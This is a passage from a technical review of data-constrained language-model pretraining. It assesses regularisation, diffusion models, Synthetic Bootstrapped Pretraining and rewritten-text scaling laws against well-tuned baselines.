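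| Move a middle passage to the end in half the texts | 3.947 | 16 |
| Replace 5 per cent of tokens, predict half the texts from right to left, and predict one to five tokens ahead, usually one | 3.805 | 68 |

Predicting all five distances equally often did not help, because the model spent too little of its training on the next token. Chen and colleagues also count moving the middle passage as a failure. Although this lowered the minimum loss, the model began to overfit as early as the baseline did, and by epoch 40 it performed worse than the baseline. They conclude that an alteration helps if it stays close to the task the model will be tested on.

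Random replacement and predicting further ahead each worked well alone, but together they gave a loss of 3.995, barely better than no alteration. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random replacement corrupts the nearby text needed to predict a distant token. The combination gave the best result of all when only 5 per cent of tokens were replaced and right-to-left prediction was added.

A synthetic document avoids some of these problems because it is still coherent text that a model can predict from left to right, though it may contain factual errors.

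The baseline in these experiments had a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual value, so the alterations may have been compensating for weak regularisation. Xu and colleagues tested masking on models that already had strong, tuned weight decay. Using a corpus of 100 million tokens, they trained each model to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with some tokens masked. Masking lowered the loss at all five model sizes and with every random seed. The reduction was 0.006 for the smallest model (72 million parameters) and 0.03 for the largest (1.4 billion).

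Masking had lowered the loss by 0.105 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The models and data differ, but the gap suggests that stronger weight decay would have provided much of masking's benefit to a weakly regularised model. On corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, Xu and colleagues estimate that the remaining benefit is still equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, though obtaining it requires processing two versions of each batch.

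In the same experiments, masking raised the largest model's accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 45 to 55 per cent. This ten-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the model started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and ended only five points above it. Most of the other changes were small.

Splitting words into tokens differently on each pass can reduce overfitting. Chai and Xiong found that this lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 epochs, but raised it by 0.021 after one epoch. Like strong weight decay, it helps only when the text repeats often enough for overfitting to be the larger problem.

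### Diffusion models and weak baselines

Diffusion language models have augmentation built into their training. The training program masks a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the masked ones from the text on both sides. Because the masked positions change each time a text is repeated, the model rarely has to solve the same problem twice.

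Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary left-to-right models on corpora of 25 to 100 million tokens. On the largest corpus, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still not overfitting. They fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to the results and got an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones.

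The diffusion model needs a lot of computation to gain this advantage. When model size and training were chosen for a single epoch, its loss was 10.65 and the ordinary model's was 7.07. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same kind of crossover at a larger scale. With 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code, their diffusion model overtook an ordinary one in a run of about 1.5 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Adding noise to the ordinary model's inputs or weights improved it, but the diffusion model still did better.

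Both groups used a weight decay of 0.1. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) varied the regularisation in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, training models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1 per cent on six language tests and the ordinary model 46.8. Raising the ordinary model's weight decay to 0.5 brought its average to 50.0. Dropout, which randomly switched off a tenth of the signals in some of the model's layers, brought it to 51.3.

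Gao and colleagues also found that masking the inputs of an ordinary model gave it almost the same loss curve as the diffusion model. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that masking did not help their ordinary models, but that training on 16 different orderings of the tokens brought the loss close to the diffusion model's. Both groups attribute the diffusion model's advantage to varied versions of the same text, but they disagree about which part of diffusion training produces it.

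Xu and colleagues made the closest comparison, on 100 million tokens. The table gives the losses for models with 257 million parameters.

| Model | Weight decay 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss is 0.28 lower than the ordinary model's. With strong weight decay, both models improve and the diffusion model's advantage disappears. The remaining difference favours the ordinary model but doesn't show that it is better, because training a diffusion model gives only an upper bound on its loss. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay for the ordinary model and reused that value for the diffusion model. Results were similarly close at 140 and 664 million parameters.

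The published experiments therefore show that diffusion models beat weakly regularised ordinary models on scarce text, but not that they beat well-regularised ones. Diffusion models might still do better in Ni and colleagues' larger comparison if both kinds of model were trained with stronger weight decay, since the small experiments don't show what happens at 10 billion tokens.

### What standard training leaves unlearned

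On Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens, standard training reached a loss of 3.75, which is 1.85 above the estimated floor for web text. Weight decay and ensembles closed an estimated 0.58 of that gap, or almost a third, without synthesised documents. Some of the rest may be unrecoverable, because a corpus that small cannot contain everything that would help to predict other web pages. If the extrapolation to 3.17 is right, better training on the same corpus can close at least that share of the gap.

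The gains are more certain for the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained. Tuning weight decay helped about as much as doubling the corpus would have, and an ensemble of five models helped nearly as much as quadrupling it. If the ratio of text needed to text available grows 1.94-fold each year, tuning weight decay would delay a shortage by about one year and the ensemble by about two. The ensemble took roughly 45 times as much computation to train as the best standard model, so it suits a developer who has far more computation than text, which is the situation Yang had in mind.

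These results support Yang's assumption that models trained repeatedly on a small corpus overfit and that regularisation helps. They also weaken the case for any one regulariser, since several that need little compute achieve much of the same reduction in loss. The diffusion results show that a new method can easily appear to extract more from a corpus when the baseline has too little weight decay. Experiments on synthesised documents can mislead in the same way unless weight decay and the number of epochs are well tuned for the model trained without those documents.

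## Experiments with documents a model synthesises from its own corpus

Yang's case for synthesised documents rests on one set of experiments, which compare them with repeating the same corpus. Yang and colleagues at Apple and Stanford presented the method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining (SBP), at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. The largest runs trained models with 6 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, counting repeats. This scale is much closer to commercial practice than that of the weight-decay experiments, which used 200 million tokens.

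### Learning to write one document from another

SBP has three steps.

1. A program finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a research paper and some code that implements its method.
2. A model that has already trained on the corpus trains further, learning to write the second document of each pair when given the first. It is now a synthesiser.
3. The synthesiser takes documents drawn at random from the corpus, called seeds, and writes new documents from them. A fresh model then trains from scratch on the corpus and the new documents together.

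First, an embedding model turned each document into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for documents on similar subjects. The program then found each document's 200 nearest neighbours and kept the pairs with a similarity above 0.75, where identical lists score 1. It discarded any pair that shared a run of 13 tokens, so that the synthesiser could not succeed by copying.

Ordinary pretraining looks for the weights θ that maximise

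Σ log p_θ(d), summed over the documents d in the corpus

The synthesiser's training maximises

Σ log p_θ(d₂ | d₁), summed over the pairs (d₁, d₂)

Only the tokens of d₂ count towards the second sum. One document can have many partners, so the synthesiser learns a range of possible documents for each seed.

SBP's synthesiser receives no instructions for what to do with a seed. EntiGraph relied on written instructions to GPT-4, and a model can follow such instructions only after further training on human examples. Because SBP works without instructions, Yang could do without an outside teacher.

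### Why the synthesiser has to infer a concept

Yang explains the method with a simple model of how documents come about. An author first picks a concept c, such as the coffeehouses of San Diego, and then writes a document about it. The probability of a document is then

P(d) = Σ P(d | c) × P(c), summed over concepts

Suppose that the two documents in a pair share a concept and are otherwise independent. Then

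P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

By Bayes' rule, the last factor is P(d₁ | c) × P(c)/P(d₁). The first document appears nowhere else on the right-hand side, so it helps predict the second only by providing information about the concept. A synthesiser that predicts d₂ as well as possible must therefore, in effect, infer which concept d₁ was generated from.

For example, suppose half the documents in a corpus are about coffeehouses and half about bookshops. "Espresso" appears in 40 per cent of the coffeehouse documents and 2 per cent of the bookshop documents, and "cappuccino" appears in 30 per cent and 1 per cent. Without a first document, the chance that d₂ mentions cappuccino is 15.5 per cent. If all one knows about d₁ is that it mentions espresso, the probability that the pair is about coffeehouses rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or 95 per cent, and the chance that d₂ mentions cappuccino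 rises to 28.6 per cent.

The same model predicts what the synthesised documents should look like as a whole. Averaging over seeds gives

Σ P(d₁) × P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c) = P(d₂)

A perfect synthesiser with an unlimited supply of real seeds would therefore write documents with exactly the same distribution as real ones. The KL penalty from synthesised text would then pull a model towards that distribution without adding bias. An actual synthesiser learns from a finite corpus and makes mistakes, so any bias comes from the gap between it and this ideal.

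Yang contrasts this with ordinary pretraining, which on this account does not use the information that one document carries about another's concept. The contrast is a little too strong, because ordinary pretraining already rewards inferring a document's concept from its opening, which helps the model predict the rest. Pairing adds practice at carrying a concept from one document to another, often in a different genre. Yang attributes the need for this practice to a weakness of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A design that could connect related documents by itself would not need SBP.

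As an illustration, Yang asked a language model to name the concept linking each synthesised document to its seed. For a Minecraft tutorial on modifying blocks and a synthesised forum question about removing them, the model gave "Block editing in Minecraft". But Yang's prompt stated as fact that the synthesiser abstracts a concept from the seed and then writes from it. The answers therefore show what such a concept might be, but they can't test whether the synthesiser works that way.

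### What the synthesised documents are like

One seed was a forum post by someone looking for good coffeehouses in San Diego. The writer ranked Caffe Calabria by far the best and complained that Café Lestat made poor espresso from the same beans. The synthesiser used the post to write a traveller's essay that discussed espresso machines and beans but hardly mentioned particular coffeehouses. In another attempt, it compared the city's coffee with New York's and praised Café Lestat as the stand-out.

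Both documents kept the seed's subject, but the second reversed the seed's verdict on Café Lestat, which a faithful rewrite would have preserved. SBP therefore produces new documents on the seeds' subjects, and the synthesiser invents much of their detail.

Yang measured how often this goes wrong by having a language model judge samples of 1,000 documents (10,000 for factual errors). The table gives the percentage of documents with each fault.

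| Fault | 3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | Real documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | 15.1 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Irrelevant to the seed | 25.6 | 7.8 | 6.0 | – |
| Near-copy of the seed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | – |
| Repeats itself | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

These error rates understate the problem, because about a third of the documents were personal or opinionated and made no claims that the judge could check. Among the rest, errors appeared in 23 per cent of documents from the model trained on the smallest corpus, 13 per cent of those from the same-sized model trained on the larger corpus, and 3 per cent of real documents. One synthesised football article described Frank Lampard playing in a Champions League final in Lisbon in 2007, a match that never took place.

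Irrelevance fell steeply when the corpus grew from 12 million to 60 million documents. Yang attributes this to the synthesiser learning more varied relations from more documents. A larger corpus is also more likely to contain a close partner for any given document. Both are reasons to expect better synthesis from a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Copying was rare throughout, which matters for regularisation, because a near-copy of a seed would be little more than another repeat of it.

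### Three settings, a baseline and an oracle

Yang drew each corpus at random from 582 million web documents totalling 482 billion tokens. Within each setting, every model trained on the same number of tokens, counting repeats.

| Parameters | Distinct real tokens | Training tokens | Synthesised tokens | Epochs on the real text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion | 75 billion | 12.5 |
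| 3 billion | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 125 billion | 17.5 |
| 6 billion | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 250 billion | 15 |

The last two columns describe the SBP runs, which never repeated a synthesised document. The baseline used its whole budget on 20 epochs of the real text. An "oracle" model was trained on far more real text to show how much a larger corpus would have helped.

Yang measured average accuracy on six question-answering tests and perplexity on three kinds of held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens. The table gives perplexity for OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages.

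| Parameters and corpus | Accuracy of baseline (per cent) | Gain from SBP (points) | Gain of oracle (points) | Perplexity of baseline | Change from SBP | Change for oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion, 10 billion tokens | 47.66 | 2.32 | 5.54 | 5.74 | −0.53 | −1.02 |
| 3 billion, 50 billion tokens | 55.35 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 4.51 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| 6 billion, 50 billion tokens | 58.29 | 1.32 | 2.26 | 4.25 | −0.06 | −0.21 |

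SBP delivered 42, 49 and 58 per cent of the oracle's gain on question answering, and about 52, 17 and 29 per cent of its gain on perplexity. Perplexity tests Yang's argument more directly because it measures how well the model predicts unseen text. On perplexity, SBP delivered a much larger share of the oracle's gain with the small corpus than with the large one.

The small corpus also better matches the shortage that Yang forecasts. It provides 3.3 tokens per parameter, close to the 3 that a model with 10 trillion parameters would get from 30 trillion tokens. The larger corpus gives the 3-billion-parameter model about 17, near the compute-optimal 20. That model was barely undertrained, and even the oracle improved its perplexity by less than 3 per cent.

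SBP's gain in perplexity was half the gain from 20 times as much text, but it was worth roughly a doubling of the corpus, because most of that extra text adds little. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 20 epochs on 10 billion tokens are worth about 118 billion fresh tokens, and 10 epochs on 20 billion are worth about 155 billion. Under the corrected Hoffmann law, that doubling would bring slightly more than half of the improvement available from 200 billion fresh tokens. SBP's gain may have been worth less than a doubling, because the formula understates the harm from overfitting and so probably understates what the first doubling would achieve. Tuned weight decay was also worth about a doubling in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although their corpora were much smaller.

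### How much of the gain is noise

The oracle had 20 times as much text only in the smallest setting. In the two larger settings, it trained about twice on the full 482-billion-token collection, which is less than ten times the size of the 50-billion-token corpus. Yang's summary of the results nonetheless gives the factor as 20.

To justify this substitution, Yang trained one 3-billion-parameter model for one epoch on 400 billion tokens and another for two epochs on 200 billion. Their average accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points, which supports the view that a second epoch is nearly as good as fresh text.

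The two models differed much more on individual tests. On WebQS, a set of short factual questions, the model with less distinct text scored 18.75 per cent and the other scored 13.58. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the other model led by 3.2 points. If these differences are all noise and the six tests vary independently, the average accuracies of two equally good models would typically differ by about 1.1 points. The gains of 0.84 and 1.32 points in the larger settings are about that size, and the gain of 2.32 points is about twice that.

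Noise also seems the most likely reason that SBP sometimes beat the oracle, as it did in 5 of the 18 comparisons in the larger settings. At 6 billion parameters, for instance, SBP gained 0.77 points on ARC-Challenge and the oracle only 0.17, although the smaller oracle had gained 3.84 points on the same test. Nearly ten times as much text seems unlikely to help the smaller model so much and the larger one hardly at all.

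SBP raised the score on all six tests in all three settings and lowered every perplexity. Noise alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, even though one model's scores on different tests are not independent. However, Yang chose how much synthesised text to use by comparing several amounts on these same tests, which favours SBP because the baseline had no comparable setting to adjust.

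The evidence that SBP works better in larger models is weaker. Almost half of SBP's total gain in the 6-billion-parameter model came from WebQS, the test on which two nearly equivalent models had differed by five points. Without WebQS, SBP's shares of the oracle's gain become 45, 45 and 49 per cent, and most of the rise with model size disappears. The first version of Yang's paper, from September 2025, covered only 3-billion-parameter models. The published version, which added the larger model, states that the results demonstrate favourable scaling with size, whereas Yang wrote in the dissertation only that they suggest it.

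### What the comparison leaves out

Yang matched the runs on training tokens but did not count the compute used to make the synthesised documents. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so generating 75 billion tokens takes about as much as training on 25 billion, an eighth of the smallest training budget. Processing the seeds, embedding the corpus and training the synthesiser add to this. The paper reports 155 million CPU hours for the search for neighbours among 60 million documents.

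The largest omission is the computation used to train the baseline. The synthesiser starts from the finished baseline model, so a developer must complete that full training run before starting the SBP run. In total, SBP needs more than twice the baseline's computation.

A developer could instead use that computation to train a larger model on the same text. Yang tried this with the 10-billion-token corpus, repeating it 20 times to train a model with 6 billion parameters.

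| Measure | Baseline, 3 billion parameters | Change from SBP | Change from doubling the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy (per cent) | 47.66 | +2.32 | +2.69 |
| Perplexity, web pages | 5.74 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Perplexity, stories | 6.87 | −0.85 | −1.10 |
| Perplexity, exam questions with answers | 3.83 | −0.36 | −0.13 |

Doubling the model's size takes roughly as many operations as SBP, and neither is clearly better. A developer might still prefer SBP, because the larger model takes more computation to run afterwards and, in Yang's trillion-token runs, used 4.5 times as many chip hours to train. The results with 6 billion parameters suggest that the two can also work together.

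The extra computation SBP needs is not a serious objection for a developer with plenty of computation and too little text. But such a developer would want to know how SBP compares with other uses of spare computation, including ensembles, and Yang did not test this.

The experiments also relied on two outside models. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which had been trained on other data, was used to pair the documents. Yang acknowledges this and argues that SBP needs only a rough decision about whether two documents are related, which a developer could get from the internal signals of the model being trained. A language model also judged samples of the synthesiser's output before each large run. Neither model wrote any training text, so little outside knowledge can have reached the final models this way, but the claim that SBP adds no information to the corpus is only approximately true of these experiments.

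### Do the results show regularisation?

If SBP works as a regulariser, it should make the real training documents harder to fit while lowering the loss on held-out ones. Yang reports perplexity and a loss curve for held-out text, but no loss on the training documents. The published results therefore don't show whether SBP narrowed the gap between training and held-out loss.

On the 10-billion-token corpus, the baseline's held-out loss at first kept pace with the oracle's, because neither model had repeated much text, while the SBP model's loss was higher than both. Later the baseline's loss levelled off and the SBP model's loss kept falling until it was clearly lower. This result is ambiguous because strong weight decay shows a similar pattern, with slightly higher loss on fresh text and lower loss after many repeats.

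Yang instead interprets the curve as a sign that the synthesised documents contain a signal that the model can't get from the real text alone. The curve fits this explanation equally well, because a model that was learning new connections between documents would also keep improving after repetition had stopped helping the baseline.

In Yang's runs, the baseline's loss levelled off but did not rise, and doubling the model's size lowered it. Severe overfitting would probably have made the loss rise and kept the larger model from doing better, as happened when Kim and colleagues used ordinary weight decay. So there may have been less overfitting for a regulariser to prevent in Yang's runs, and some of the gain may have come from something other than regularisation.

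The amounts of synthesised text that worked best offer some support for the view that it acts as a regulariser. Yang found that the best share was 37.5 per cent of training tokens for the small corpus but only 12.5 per cent for the larger one, even though the synthesiser had become more accurate. With 6 billion parameters, the best share rose to 25 per cent. This fits the usual pattern for regularisers, whose best strength falls with more real data and rises with model size, as it did for weight decay. But Yang tried only two nonzero amounts in each of the larger settings, and the 6-billion-parameter model did best with the larger one, so its true optimum may be higher. For the small corpus, most accuracy scores peaked near 75 billion synthesised tokens, while perplexity on web pages and stories was still falling at 100 billion, the most that Yang tried.

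Yang also trained a synthesiser on random pairs of documents, to check that SBP depends on real relations between documents and is not just generic augmentation. The embedding model gave these average similarities:

| Documents compared | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| The two documents in a related pair | 0.79 |
| Two random documents | 0.15 |
| A seed and the document written by the SBP synthesiser | 0.66 |
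| A seed and the document written by the random-pair synthesiser | 0.32 |

This confirms that training on related pairs teaches the synthesiser to stay on topic. It does not show that staying on topic helps the final model, because Yang reports no model trained on the random-pair documents.

A model trained on documents from a random-pair synthesiser would have been a useful control. When pairs are random, the first document contains no information about the second, so the best the synthesiser can do is ignore the seed and write a plausible document. Training on its output would be close to self-distillation, which lowered held-out loss in Kim and colleagues' experiments without any pairing. If the random-pair documents had helped as much as SBP's, that would be strong evidence against the shared-concept explanation, but Yang's idea that synthesised text acts as a regulariser would remain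 plausible. If they had helped much less, the relations between documents would account for most of the gain.

A further control would train a model on related documents placed one after the other, with no synthesis. Other researchers have grouped documents this way. Yang objects that context length limits the approach, but did not compare it with SBP. The comparison would show whether SBP's gain comes from learning the relations between documents or from the synthesised text.

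The most important missing test is a comparison with a strongly regularised baseline. Yang's published training recipe, which all the runs used, specifies the batch size and learning rate but gives no value for weight decay and mentions no search for a better one. Yang's dissertation cites Kim and colleagues' finding on strong weight decay but reports no SBP experiment that uses strong weight decay. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much of SBP's gain a developer could get by changing weight decay alone.

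Such a test should tune weight decay and the number of epochs separately for the baseline and for SBP, then compare their held-out losses. Yang notes that SBP can't be studied at very small sizes to save compute, because a small synthesiser may not write coherent text. But tuning the baseline doesn't require a synthesiser. Five runs in the smallest setting, each with a different weight decay, would have taken 55,000 chip hours at 11,000 each, less than the 59,000 used for the single trillion-token baseline with 3 billion parameters.

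Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, made this kind of comparison for a different sort of synthesised text. Their baseline, with weight decay and the number of epochs both tuned, reached a held-out loss of 3.55. Adding rewrites of its 200 million training tokens lowered the loss to 3.41. An outside model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote the rewrites, so some of the gain may come from what that model had learned from other data. Synthesised text can therefore still help a well-regularised model, but the experiment does not show whether text from a synthesiser trained only on the same corpus would do so.

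## Experiments with rewritten text and the scaling laws fitted to them

A rewriter restates one document in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, and stays closer to its source than SBP's synthesiser does. Developers already train released models on rewrites, and researchers have tested rewrites often enough to fit scaling laws. Rewrites bear directly on Yang's fourth premise because a faithful rewrite adds no information to its source.

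### What an outside rewriter brings with it

Most rewriting models have trained on far more text than the corpus they rewrite, so a model trained on their output may improve because that output contains knowledge from the additional text, rather than because rewriting acts as regularisation.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, ran experiments with outside rewriters and with rewriters trained on the same corpus. For the outside rewriter they used SmolLM2-1.7B, which had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including large collections of code and mathematics. They took its rewrites from FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), and mixed them with the original pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

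The borrowed knowledge was clearest on code, which FineWeb-Edu largely lacks. In runs of 10^22 operations, replacing all the natural text with rewrites cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte, although less than 1 per cent of the lines in the rewrites were code. But on ordinary web pages and Wikipedia, the estimated best share of rewrites was zero at every budget used to fit the law.

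In 2025, Kang and colleagues reported the largest study with an outside rewriter. They trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on mixtures of web text and text generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. The best mixtures contained about 30 per cent rewrites. Models trained only on rewrites or only on textbook-style synthetic text did worse than models trained on natural text. Roberts and colleagues note that the scaling laws fitted to these runs project a lower loss with unlimited data for mixtures containing rewrites than for natural text alone. Regularisation could explain why about 30 per cent worked best, but the lower projected loss suggests that the rewrites also covered something the web text lacked.

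### A discount for derived tokens

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, asked how much a derived token (one that is repeated or part of a paraphrase) is worth compared with a fresh one. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, an outside model, wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document.

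Their law applies Muennighoff and colleagues' discount for repeats to derived tokens of both kinds. In that formula R* acts as a ceiling, since derived text can add at most R* times the corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues treated it as a constant, whereas Qin and colleagues let it depend on the number of distinct natural tokens, U, and the size of the model, N:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

The fitted exponents ρ and σ are −0.42 and −0.41 for repetition and −1.52 and −1.30 for paraphrasing. The value of paraphrases therefore falls much faster than the value of repetition as models and corpora grow. The table gives the ceilings implied by the fitted constants.

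| Parameters | Natural tokens per parameter | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 20 | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million | 3 | 8.9 | 13 |
| 600 million | 20 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

One paraphrase of every document is worth 0.96 times as much as the same amount of fresh text when the ceiling is 13, and almost nothing when the ceiling is 0.03. Qin and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing suits small models with little training text and becomes ineffective from about 7 billion parameters.

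That size is nearly twelve times the largest model they trained. To test how well the law extrapolates, they fitted it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of larger ones. The typical error was about 8 per cent, falling to about 5 per cent when the fit included slightly larger models. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, rewrites lowered the loss by only 4 per cent, so errors this large could easily hide a useful gain.

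The design also puts paraphrases at a disadvantage. In the paraphrasing runs, each natural document appeared only once, so four paraphrases of every document would make up about 80 per cent of the training text if they were as long as the originals. Kang and colleagues' best mixtures had a much smaller share of paraphrases. A developer short of text would probably repeat the originals and add some paraphrases, but Qin and colleagues did not test that combination.

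The limit of 7 billion parameters also assumes that the corpus grows with the model. Substituting the exponents for paraphrasing into the formula gives

R* = K × U^(−1.52) × N^(0.22)

If the corpus stays the same size, which is the case Yang had in mind, the ceiling rises slightly as the model grows. But the ceiling falls steeply as U increases. For 10 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.00004, so paraphrases would add almost nothing. That calculation applies the law to a corpus 1,000 times larger than any used to fit it.

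### A law that charges for rewriting

Roberts and colleagues assume that rewrites change the loss a model approaches, rather than how quickly more tokens reduce it. Let D be the total number of training tokens, counting repeats and rewrites, and f the share of them that are rewrites. The law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(f) + F(f, D, U)

The first two terms are the size and data terms of the Hoffmann law. The data term counts rewritten and natural tokens equally, so any difference between them must come from the other two terms.

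E(f) replaces the constant E. It is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text from the mixture:

E(f) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)f) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)f)

The formula divides the test text into a part that natural text covers better, with weight λₙ, and a part that rewrites cover better, with weight λₛ. The constant ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the first part compared with natural text, and ρₛ measures how well natural text covers the second part compared with rewrites. Removing natural text raises the first logarithmic term, and adding rewrites lowers the second. If neither source covered the other's part at all, the best share of rewrites would be λₛ/(λₙ + λₛ).

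The last term is a penalty for repeating natural text:

F = P × (1 − f)^s × ((1 − f)D/U − 1)

Here (1 − f)D/U is the number of epochs on the natural text, and the penalty is zero below one epoch. The linear penalty comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws*. Roberts and colleagues added the factor (1 − f)^s so that rewrites can make each repeat less harmful.

They also charge for the computation used in rewriting. If the rewriter has M parameters, the total is

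C = 6ND + 4MfD

The rewriter uses 2M operations to read each token of the source and another 2M to write each token of the rewrite. When the rewriter is as large as the model in training, producing a rewritten token and training on it takes 10N operations, compared with 6N to train on a natural token. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. Qin and colleagues and Kang and colleagues did not count the compute used for rewriting, so their results describe how best to use rewrites when producing them takes no compute.

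When text is plentiful and a separate model of fixed size does the rewriting, the compute used for rewriting matters less as the trained model grows. The estimated best share of rewrites therefore rises from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32 per cent at 10^22.

### Rewriters trained on the same corpus

In their second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They excluded pages collected after 2022 to keep out text written by language models. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and paired each with a rewriter of the same size that had trained for one epoch on the same corpus.

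To teach each rewriter to follow instructions, Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,000 examples. GLM-5.2, an outside model, produced them by rewriting 1,000 documents from the corpus in four styles: mathematical exercises, lists of questions and answers, tables, and tutorials. The examples totalled 7 million tokens, about 0.14 per cent of the size of the corpus, so they could add little outside knowledge.

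They tried six shares of rewritten text at eight compute budgets, ranging from enough for 3 epochs on the natural text to enough for 24. They mainly measured average loss on Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text that includes web pages, social media and code. Models of every size began to overfit beyond 3 epochs when trained on natural text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 0.13 at the smallest budget to 0.71 at the largest.

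The fitted law explains this result. The table splits the law's predictions for the 3-billion-parameter model at the largest budget into their parts, in bits per byte. The floor includes the size term because N is fixed.

| Share of rewrites | Epochs on natural text | Floor | Data term | Penalty for repeats | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 1.078 | 0.030 | 0.400 | 1.508 |
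| 0.47 | 9.7 | 1.089 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 1.166 |
| 0.71 | 4.7 | 1.127 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 1.171 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.241 | 0.042 | 0 | 1.283 |

At these shares, rewrites raise the floor but remove most of the penalty for repeats. A regulariser with some bias should behave this way, and the result fits Yang's account well. Part of the reduction occurs because rewrites replace repeats. At a share of 0.47, having fewer repeats would by itself lower the penalty to 0.151. The remaining drop to 0.040 comes from the factor (1 − f)^s, which describes regularisation in the strict sense. The fits were worse at every model size without this factor, but Roberts and colleagues warn that the data determine s poorly.

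The natural-only run in the first row is a weak baseline, since no developer would continue for 24 epochs while the loss was rising. Using its best checkpoint instead lowers the measured loss from 1.512 to 1.241. The best mixture reached about 1.165, so stopping early removes more than three quarters of the apparent advantage of rewriting. Under the fitted law, the best natural-only loss is slightly lower, about 1.23 after roughly four epochs. At least one mixture with rewrites still beat the best natural-only run at every model size.

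The law also predicts fairly well at budgets outside the fit. Roberts and colleagues fitted it to the six smaller budgets and used it to predict the best share at the two larger ones. For the smaller models, the predicted shares were the best of the six or very close to it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the law predicted 0.47 at both budgets, but 0.71 worked best. Using 0.47 instead raised the loss by 0.5 and 1.14 per cent.

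Question answering was an exception to the general benefit. Natural text alone worked best on it up to a training budget of 6 epochs for the 3-billion-parameter model and 9 epochs for the two middle sizes, and at all but one budget for the smallest model. On mathematics and code, mixtures worked best at every budget for the largest model, probably partly because one of the four chosen styles consists of mathematical exercises. Choosing the styles adds outside knowledge about what kinds of text are useful, even if the rewriter adds few outside facts.

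How the rewriter is trained to follow instructions also matters. When Roberts and colleagues replaced their 4,000 training examples with the procedure used for SmolLM2, the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average. Code and one general mixture of text accounted for 80 per cent of this improvement. The alternative rewriter was still pretrained only on the 5 billion tokens, so limiting only the pretraining corpus does not exclude every outside influence.

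The examples that Roberts and colleagues published include serious mistakes by the rewriting models. One source text recommended cool drinks and painkillers for a child with a sore throat, and said that a doctor might prescribe antibiotics for a bacterial infection. The 3-billion-parameter model turned this into a table that listed removing the tonsils as a self-care step for bacterial infections. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate styles and did not measure how often such errors occur. Since the rewrites lowered the loss despite these errors, the gain seems unlikely to come from more accurate facts.

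A test with different rewriters supports the same conclusion. For the 1-billion-parameter model, at a training budget equal to 12 epochs, a 0.13 share of rewritten text worked about as well whether the rewriter had 550 million parameters or 3 billion. When the training text consisted entirely of rewrites, those from the larger rewriter gave a loss 0.069 bits per byte lower. A rewriter's ability therefore seems to matter most when its text makes up most of the training mix.

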